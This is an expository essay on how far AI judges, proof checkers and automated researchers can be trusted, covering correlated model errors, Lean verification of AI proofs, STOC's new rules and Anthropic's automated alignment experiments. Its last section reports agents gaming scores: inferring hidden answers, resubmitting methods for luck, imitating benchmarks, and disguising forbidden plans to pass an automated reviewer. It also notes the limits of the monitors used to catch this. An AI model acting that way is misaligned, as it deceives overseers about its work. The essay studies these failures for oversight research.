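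*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) suggests the opposite. It tested 12 models on everyday reasoning questions that contain a trap. The most similar failures were among weaker open models, while Claude Opus 4.7, one of the stronger models, was in all five of the least similar pairs. Repeating the 2025 analyses on the strongest current models would be a better test than any of these three.

### Why the errors coincide

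Some of the overlap in models' mistakes would occur without a common cause. Two judges that each accept 20% of false claims will both accept 4% of them by chance. A tendency to answer "yes" increases the overlap. If one judge accepts 60% of false claims and another accepts 70%, both must accept at least 30% of the same claims.

Some claims are also harder than others for every model. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that popular misconceptions and misleading wording cause many of the shared errors. They did not test this, but it would explain why changing the model family helps so little.

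Models also tend to favor the same wrong answers. On items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", although this was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated, raising their average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456.

Kim, Garg and colleagues found more shared errors between models with the same developer or the same underlying architecture. Goel and colleagues found that the link between capability and similarity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that using a very different architecture might not be enough to increase diversity. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same public text, which is a likely cause of shared errors, but none of these comparisons isolates its effect.

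### Reading internal states instead of answers

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether models share fewer errors in their internal activity than in their written answers. They gave 15 open models from five families short claims about facts, common misconceptions, written passages and film reviews. They judged each claim in two ways, using the model's own answer about whether it was true and using a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones based on the model's internal activity.

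The researchers adjusted the answer threshold so that both types of judge accepted the same share of claims. Pairs of models then agreed that 13.3% of false claims were true when the judgments came from their answers, and 9.1% when the judgments came from probes.

| | Answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap expected by chance | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Overlap due to correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |

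Almost all of the gain came from better accuracy, since errors were about as correlated for probes (0.28) as for answers (0.25). The comparison also favors the probes because they were trained on labeled claims, while the models answered without such training.

### A check without an answer key

Calculating false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues detect some of it without this knowledge by pairing each claim with an opposite so that exactly one of the two is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two judges that each accept both have accepted the same false claim.

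Suppose two judges assess 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those, both judges also accept the true claim. The check then proves that false agreement is at least 6%. In the other four, at least one judge accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That judge's answers are consistent, so the check cannot distinguish them from correct ones.

After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say "yes", this check caught between 30% and 78% of false agreement between answers, depending on the dataset. For probes, the range was 5% to 77%. The check works worst on judges trained to be consistent, which are the ones people would most want to use, because such judges usually repeat the same mistakes.

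Using it on research would require pairs of opposite statements in which exactly one must be true, such as "the training and test data overlap" and "the training and test data do not overlap." "Method A beats method B" and "method B beats method A" would not work, because both are false if the methods tie.

Checking the claims that the probes were least confident about can help people find the remaining errors. Among the claims that both probes accepted, 23% of the tenth closest to the threshold were false, compared with 10% of a random sample. This method misses errors that both probes were confident about.

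### Choosing a judge from another family

People often recommend checking one company's model with another's. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, doing so lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Correlation accounts for only about half of the false agreement. If two judges each accept 20% of false claims, which is close to the average for the first type of probe, they both accept 9.8% of false claims at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26. Cutting both error rates from 20% to about 17%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce false agreement just as much.

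The measured gain was even smaller than in this example because two of the five families contained only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. Among the other three families, mixing reduced the overlap due to correlation by 1.1 percentage points, while chance overlap rose by 0.2 points. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair is much more informative than knowing who made the models.

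Other studies also show that model family doesn't reliably predict which models make the same mistakes. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. But the most correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models.

A more direct approach is to select models that produce text differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed pairs of responses from 38 models to everyday prompts. If two responses compress much better together than separately, they share a lot of structure. The researchers removed the effects of length and of how often each character appears, then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Models that produced text more differently made the same mistakes less often,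 and panels of five chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels. Selecting models this way can therefore make their errors more independent, but only modestly.

### Whether accuracy matters more than independence

The probe results support the view that people should choose the most accurate judges and give less weight to diversity. Chen's results partly support it. On a hard benchmark, majority votes by three models were on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because the weaker models outvoted it. But when the models were about equally accurate, combining different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than using repeated answers from the best one.

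However, accuracy has a clear advantage only when judges make many errors. The table below applies the false agreement formula to two equally accurate judges whose errors start with a correlation of 0.36.

| Error rate of each judge | False agreement | After halving both error rates | After halving the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.37% | 0.18% | 0.19% |

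Better accuracy reduces false agreement much more than lower correlation does when the error rate is 20%, but the two help almost equally when it is 1%. Errors that rare seldom coincide by chance, so correlation causes 97% of the false agreement. The judges that Gorbett and colleagues tested were in the 20% case, and a strong model checking simple claims may be in the 1% case.

The table also assumes that accuracy can improve while correlation stays the same. If more capable models make more similar mistakes, as both 2025 studies found, some of the benefit of better accuracy will disappear. A sensible policy is to reject inaccurate judges first, then choose from the rest those whose mistakes are most independent.

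### Human judges

Human reviewers also share biases and can all miss the same flaw. In the conference experiment that Kim, Deng and colleagues recount, 78 of 79 reviews failed to identify a planted flaw. This can happen even if reviewers' errors are uncorrelated. If each reviewer has a 99% chance of missing a flaw, two independent reviewers will both miss it 98% of the time.

The available comparisons suggest that people's errors are more independent than models' errors. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models on the same three sets of questions. This comparison favors people because the answer most people chose was counted as correct, and because Kohli built the human panels by drawing random answers from the pool, which removes any bias that one person repeats across questions.

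Forecasts can be checked against actual outcomes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites earlier research that put the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for effective votes, three forecasters would count as about 1.2 votes if their errors had a correlation of 0.77, and 2.1 if it were 0.2. The human figure comes from different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

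*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared models with people as raters of essays, dialogues and other written work. On five of the six sets with several human raters, the models' ratings matched the human average about as well as one human rater's ratings matched the others'. But the models agreed with each other more closely than the people did. On such tasks, one model might therefore replace one human rater without much loss, but adding a second model would probably help less than adding a second person.

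### From short claims to research papers

Rao and Callison-Burch also studied a task closer to judging research than labeling claims true or false. Their five AI judges applied written criteria to 5,003 items, including answers to chemistry questions and essays by language learners. Two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were fast classifiers that pick from fixed answers without writing text. The other three were ordinary language models. When Jev was wrong but highly confident, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% that would be expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models made the same errors too. Most judges graded more harshly than people did, so part of this agreement may reflect grading standards that differ from people's.

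The multiple-choice format of the 2025 studies probably makes joint failure look rarer than it is in open-ended work, such as looking for a flaw, where a reviewer has no list of options to choose from. In a large pool, some model will usually guess the right option. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. Every question got a correct answer from at least one model in the multiple-choice format, but ten (12.7%) got none when the models had to write their own answers.

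Gorbett and colleagues also used fixed claims from existing datasets. They warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing, as when an AI reviewer reads an AI-written paper.

Peer review has an advantage over these tests because reviewers give reasons. An editor does not have to count votes and can act on a broken proof that only one reviewer found. The AI reviewers' comments on Nature-family papers overlapped more than the human reviewers' did, but each AI reviewer still raised some points that the others missed. For factual errors, the most relevant measure is therefore how often every reviewer misses the same flaw. The seven planted errors that every system missed in Litvak's test are a small example.

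This evidence applies less directly to judgements of importance, because they have no answer key. Researchers can measure whether models agree with each other more than people do, as Rao and Callison-Burch did for essays, but they cannot calculate a false agreement rate.

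## Mathematics: when a computer can check the proof

Two models can accept the same false claim because they learned from much the same text. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by using a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, where each definition and step has one exact meaning. Researchers can therefore delegate checks of correctness more safely in mathematics than in any other field.

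### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, a widely used proof assistant, treats a number as even if it equals some whole number added to itself. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, suppose a = k + k and b = m + m. Then a + b = (k + k) + (m + m) = (k + m) + (k + m), which is k + m added to itself. A human reader accepts the rearrangement at a glance, but in Lean it has to follow from earlier theorems about the order and grouping of additions, and those theorems have to follow from the definition of addition.

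Writing out every such step is tedious, so Lean users let automated tools or AI models fill in the details. These tools don't have to be reliable, because whatever they produce goes to Lean's kernel, a program that checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. Users need to trust only the kernel, which is short enough for experts to inspect.

A different kind of check is to ask an AI model whether a proof is right. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading venue for theoretical computer science, offered this to authors preparing submissions for its 2026 conference. STOC's *Experimental Program* used a tool based on Google's Gemini model and tuned for mathematical rigor. Such a tool can read a paper as written, with no translation into a formal language. But its answer doesn't guarantee that the proof is correct, and it may miss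 the same gap that the authors missed.

The kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. According to a discussion on Lean Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, a proof can pass the check without proving the intended claim if its author changed the theorem's statement or assumed extra axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A tool called Comparator looks for both by comparing the proof with a reference file that contains the intended statement.

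Someone still has to read that file and the definitions behind it. Lean's main mathematical library sets 1/0 equal to 0, for example, so a formula can hold in Lean at a point where most authors would call it undefined. Reading a statement is usually far less work than reading its proof, but the reader has to know the subject.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to these equations can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a check in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

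OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents reached the proof 88 hours after the effort began, and that the model GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) points out that formalizing one textbook page used to take about 40 hours. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page paper would have taken 6,640 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. OpenAI also published the Lean code, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can run the check without taking the company's word for the mathematics.

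The formal statement needed care because the official problem accepts any of four answers. Statements A and B say that smooth motion never breaks down when no outside force acts on the fluid, while C and D say that it can break down under a smooth force. OpenAI proved C and D. A reader who remembers the problem as being about a fluid with no outside force would have to notice the force in the formal statement, because the kernel would accept the proof whether or not they did.

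The kernel also checks only the Lean proof, which can differ from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The model instead returned a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. A careless user could conclude that Lean had confirmed the faulty argument.

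They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean theorems need m + 5. The weaker bound was evidently enough for the final theorem, but the Lean code gives no assurance to a mathematician who uses the sharper bound in other work. Elsewhere, the Lean code and the paper use different arguments to reach different bounds on an effect of pressure.

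Bastounis and colleagues want the written proof to go through ordinary peer review, because Lean has shown only that the theorem is true. They do not claim that the proof is wrong. They also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible mathematical texts, so people can still compare one paper with its Lean version, and models can help. After the researchers named the lemma that worried them, GPT-6 Astra found the mismatch in under four minutes.

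Lean also cannot show where an idea came from. OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumor that turned out to concern work on related equations by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. The company says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of OpenAI's products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

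### The Fields medallists' objection

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published three days after the announcement, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. The medallists accept that models can now solve major open problems, but they object that AI companies treat such problems as a benchmark, when solving them was only ever a proxy for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians simplified over many years until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas." They also complain that companies rush to announce results without a proper write-up or full credit to earlier work.

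When people found all the proofs, a correct proof was good evidence that somebody understood the problem. Lean gives stronger evidence than before that a proof is correct, but a correct proof from a model doesn't show that any person understands the problem.

More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week. The reply hardest to dismiss comes from Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He argues that building on formally verified machine proofs extends this practice, and that mathematicians can study the proofs afterwards and decide which parts are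 worth understanding.

Nguyen is right about how mathematicians use theorems. But each part of the classification had authors who could answer questions about it, whereas at first there may be nobody who can do that for a model's proof. Mathematicians can come to understand such a proof if they put in the work. Aaronson, in *Podcast about the Topic*, discusses an OpenAI model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin studied the proof with several leading experts and with GPT-6 Astra, then explained it in two talks. Hundreds of minor results probably won't get the attention that famous ones will.

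Other critics share more of the medallists' concern. Gowers (2026), who also holds a Fields Medal, agrees in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that mathematics faces a crisis. But Gowers says that some mathematicians seek understanding mainly to solve problems, and does not want to tell them that their attitude is wrong. M. Levent Doğan, the other respondent in Proofs and Prompts, says that universities and journals rewarded the output of papers long before AI, and that the medallists missed a chance to demand a change.

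Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, proposes giving mathematicians academic credit for a "motivated explanation" much as they get it for a new proof. No proof-checking kernel can check whether an explanation is good, so people would have to judge it.

### STOC's rules for 2027

STOC is already trying to judge more than correctness. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its organizers say AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. They feared the 99-member program committee would receive too many papers to discuss properly. They also expected more mediocre work from people who don't know the field's standards, and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions. The committee adopted five rules, which it calls experiments.

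The first limits each author to five submissions so that the committee has enough time for each paper. The limit also makes prolific authors choose which papers to submit. A model can make a sixth paper easy to write, so the choice of five gives some indication of which results an author considers important.

The second rule lets reviewers see the authors' names. The committee wants authors to stand behind their work, and the rule tests whether they will risk their reputations on it. Names also make it easier to avoid reviewers with conflicts of interest. But reviewers may favor famous authors, which NeurIPS tries to prevent by hiding the names.

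The third makes every submission public. This partly tests whether a paper is ready, since authors are less likely to submit an unfinished draft that everyone can read. It also removes the confidentiality problem of a reviewer giving an unpublished paper to a model.

The fourth, which requires a video, is the most direct attempt to measure understanding. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20-to-30-minute talk on why the problem matters, how the proof works and what made it difficult. AI may help with the slides, but a listed author must appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

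A recording cannot show whether an author can answer questions, which is one of the committee's concerns. An author could rehearse a script that a model wrote. A short live interview would be harder to fake, but it would take much more of the reviewers' time. The rule could also penalize people who understand their work but present it badly.

Under the fifth rule, authors and reviewers may use models if they disclose how. Reviewers may use them to check correctness or look for earlier work, but must evaluate the paper themselves. Readers can learn from an honest disclosure how people divided the work with a model. At ICML, many reviewers broke the rules on model use.

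The conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, contained 1,665 papers in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions. The committee had guessed 1,200 to 1,600. Submissions roughly doubled despite the limit of five, although there might have been even more without it. Such a limit restricts only the most prolific authors, not newcomers with one paper each. None of the rules requires a formal proof, so for most papers, even judging correctness will still depend on reviewers and the models they consult.

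### More findings, less understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett anticipated much of this dispute in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Nature, 2024). They argue that AI tools can lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. Scientists trust the tools because they seem fast, objective and free of human limits, and this trust can create three illusions. Scientists may think they understand something because a tool can predict or explain it. They may believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tool. They may also treat the tool as neutral, although it reflects its training data and its makers' choices. Messeri and Crockett compare the result to farming a single crop, which is productive but vulnerable.

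The mathematical evidence fits their first claim fairly well. STOC's committee changed its rules because authors can now solve problems they do not understand. In 정 (2026), *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, the South Korean mathematician Sang-il Oum describes a growing number of papers by people outside mathematics who used a model to find a counterexample to a small problem. Oum says these people often do not understand the content, and their papers are often hard to read.

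But mathematicians as a group do not seem to be under an illusion. The medallists noticed the lack of understanding within days and complained about it publicly. Individual authors are more likely to be under it, as are readers who assume that Lean has checked the proof in front of them. Moshkovitz's work shows that an AI proof can be the starting point for human understanding.

The evidence that AI narrows the questions people ask is weaker. *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, in The Next Web, reports Gowers's observation that almost all the most celebrated results from language models are counterexamples. The Navier–Stokes result is also a counterexample, a case in which smooth motion breaks down. If companies choose problems that models are good at, mathematics could drift toward questions that a single clever construction can settle. But Gowers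 also says that models can prove difficult statements, and the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is an example. The pattern may reflect what models could do at the time, and a list of famous successes does not show what most mathematicians work on.

Broader data give Messeri and Crockett more support. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 4.6% narrower. The researchers suggest that AI draws scientists toward areas with plenty of data. The study is observational, and much of the work it covers used older machine-learning tools, so it provides little evidence about models that write proofs.

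## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers and how their work was checked

Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. Alignment research has no checker that reliable, but solutions to some of its problems can be scored, so an AI agent can try an idea, see how well it worked and try again. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published two experiments in which Claude agents worked this way with little human help, and in both they outscored human researchers. How far to trust those scores depends on how they were checked, and Claude models did several of the checks.

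### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem by using a weak model in place of the people and a stronger model in place of the future system. The weak model labels training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the strong model learns from those labels. A good training method helps the strong model avoid copying the weak model's mistakes.

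Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how well a method does this:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 70% of the time has recovered half the gap, since (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

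*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used two small open models, one with about eight times as many parameters as the other. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. (In the example above, these scores would correspond to accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.) The agents' work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

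The agents shared their findings and code but chose their own experiments. One of their methods treated the teacher's labels as fallible evidence. It compared them with the strong model's own predictions, estimated how often the teacher was wrong on different kinds of examples, and trained the student on corrected labels. It then used the improved student to correct the labels again.

The comparison favors the agents in two ways. The researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. They never saw the correct answers, but they could use the scores to choose which methods to keep, so, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the test set was no longer really a test set. A score of 0.97 after hundreds of hours of this feedback probably overstates how well the method would do on fresh data.

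### Mixed results elsewhere

The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks: judging whether mathematics solutions and code were correct. They allowed changes only to the methods' settings. *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding, because it relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

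Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's system for training its commercial models. Performance rose by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's announcement describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but the paper identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had scored 0.78 on the original task. The result therefore doesn't show how the best method would have done. The researchers suspect they got too little information from Claude because they only asked it to choose between A and B. They also conclude that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents used to develop them.

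### How the agents gamed the scores

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. They exploited patterns in the data. For example, the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the code against tests to find out whether it worked. Others trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Agents also worked out some of the hidden answers by tracking how their scores from the scoring service changed.

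Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. But none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and whenever they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. At looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

Researchers often test a method on somewhat different data to find out whether it has only learned the quirks of the first dataset. This check did not work well here. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the harder problems set aside for testing, presumably because those problems had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make all three datasets difficult to game, but only the chat data resisted gaming well enough for the agents' main search. They recommend testing agents'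 ideas on entirely new datasets.

### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment was closer to the work of preparing a model for release. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to retrain small open models to reduce ten alignment failures. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), inventing facts, and complying with disguised harmful requests. The researchers deliberately chose failures that existing benchmarks can measure. They cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which argues that automated research is more dangerous where flawed human judgement would let errors through.

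Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before testing it. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model, and the agent started again.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. For example, a method that closes 90%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 36%. A method that makes no progress on even one benchmark has a geometric mean of zero.

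This design choice made a large difference. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimize a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model processes), the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse. The agents had found a way to do well on one test without fixing the underlying problem.

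### Hidden benchmarks and model-run audits

The agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve but never saw the test questions. One more benchmark for each failure was hidden from them and measured the same kind of failure in a different setting, such as a new set of games for power seeking. These barriers did not depend on the agents' honesty, because the operating system kept the data under a separate user account that the agents could not read, and the scoring program returned only overall results.

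For all ten failures, the method with the highest main score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. For each failure, the researchers then ran further tests on whichever of the leading methods had the best hidden score. Choosing methods this way made the hidden benchmark a less independent test, so they relied on behavioral audits for the final check.

The audits used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents a difficult situation and talks to the model under test. A grader model then scores the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles. The agents' methods did better than no training on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained.

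The audits also suggest that the last part of the agents' effort achieved little. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they cannot tell whether improvement stops or only slows. Still, on deception, choosing the method with the highest benchmark score gave no detectable advantage over choosing a mid-ranked one.

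Finally, the researchers checked whether the retrained models had lost general abilities. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the August announcement, reports fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". The paper's appendix supports a weaker claim. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The tests were so small that a method could usually pass unless a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points, so they could rule out a collapse in ability but not a substantial loss.

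### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The team implemented each idea and trained the target model with it three times. The agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

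However, the people had only one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents tested about 150 methods for each failure. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A researcher who learned that an idea had narrowly failed that check might have fixed it in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

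The announcement's most striking figures are for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. These figures compare the agents' best methods, averaged over several runs, with the average of six people's ideas. Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the best person closed roughly 60 to 70% of the gap. The two leading ideas were also similar, since both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting true ones.

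Picking the best of about 150 methods also inflates the agents' result. If all 150 were equally good and chance moved each measured score with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The real methods differed in quality, so the actual bias is probably smaller, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge it. Luck also raised the best human score, though by less, because there were only about four human ideas per failure. The audits avoid this problem because the researchers did not use them to choose the methods.

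The researchers also started 30 runs from a human idea each, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This is some evidence that the agents didn't need an expert to tell them where to start on these problems. They still depended on people's earlier work, because both sets of runs began with a survey of the published literature.

### Agents that settle on the same ideas

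In April, Wen and colleagues gave nine agents different, deliberately vague starting directions and compared them with nine agents that received none. One direction was to use tools for examining a model's internal workings, and another was to give some training examples more weight. The undirected agents quickly converged on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. They still scored nearly three times as high as the human baseline, but the directed agents improved faster and reached a higher final score.

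To measure variety, the researchers had Claude sort the ideas into 11 families and calculated the Shannon entropy of the result,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If all nine agents work on one family, H is 0. If they divide almost evenly between two, it is about 1, and if each works on a different one, it is about 3.2. Entropy fell quickly among the undirected agents, while the assigned directions kept it from collapsing.

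Assigned directions did not have the same effect in August. On some teams, Chen and colleagues gave each of the five agents a different human idea for resisting jailbreaks. These teams started with more variety (1.9 bits, against 1.5 for teams that shared one idea), but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. Teams with five ideas, one idea or none all ended up near 0.4 bits and performed about equally well. The August ideas were specific, and the instructions let agents abandon them, which may explain the difference from April. The tasks also differed, and nobody has run an experiment to separate these explanations.

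The methods proposed in the August study were often similar. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer one response over another. This did not seem to hurt the scores, which kept rising as variety declined slightly. But most of the improvement came in the first quarter of a run, before the later narrowing. Benchmark scores also can't be used to detect a side effect of the shared approach if none of the tests measures it. Having 150 candidates then offers little protection, because nearly all of them will have that side effect.

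Forcing the agents to be more original had mixed results. Chen and colleagues ran two searches in which a Claude judge rejected any method it did not find surprising enough. The benchmark scores matched or beat those from ordinary searches. In the audits, the winning method did much better than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. With one run for each failure, this is only weak evidence that a less obvious method may sometimes work better outside the benchmarks.

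### What the 2.4% means

After the August runs, Claude monitors searched the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning, for cheating. They confirmed it in 39 cases, or 2.4%, which the researchers excluded. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a higher score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, they tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. Some cases fall into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

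The 2.4% is the rate of detected cheating. The true rate would be 3.0% if the monitors caught 80% of all cheating, and 8.1% if they caught only 30%. Chen and colleagues do not estimate what share the monitors caught. One way to estimate it would be to plant known examples of cheating in the records and count how many the monitors find.

Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. This argument is reasonable for agents that make little effort to hide what they are doing, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is weaker for later models. It also doesn't cover shortcuts that neither the agent nor the monitor recognizes as cheating. In April, the human researchers had not foreseen any of the tricks.

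Evidence from outside Anthropic shows how easily people can miss this behavior. The Arcadia Impact paper *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects in which teams of Claude agents worked for up to about 16 hours and typically submitted a couple of hundred results. After one project, the researcher in charge reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. But when the team paused copies of the agents mid-run and asked what they were doing, it found that one agent had submitted more than ten nearly identical entries in a row to exploit noise in the scoring, and another had started optimizing directly for the score meant to serve as the final test.

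A person reading hundreds of results naturally looks for confirmation of what they already expect, and the Arcadia team warns that asking an AI to search the logs can introduce the same bias. Questioning an agent mid-run has a different limitation, because the agent can lie.

### Which checks were independent of Claude

The August experiment had many layers of checking, but Claude models made up several of them.

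| What needed checking | Who or what checked it | Independent of Claude? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each benchmark measured the intended failure | Researchers, who read about 25 questions and 25 answers | Yes |
| Whether agents could read the hidden data | Operating-system permissions | Yes |
| Whether models kept their general abilities | Fixed rules for marking answers | Yes |
| Whether models improved on the benchmarks | Fixed rules for some, AI judges for others | Partly |
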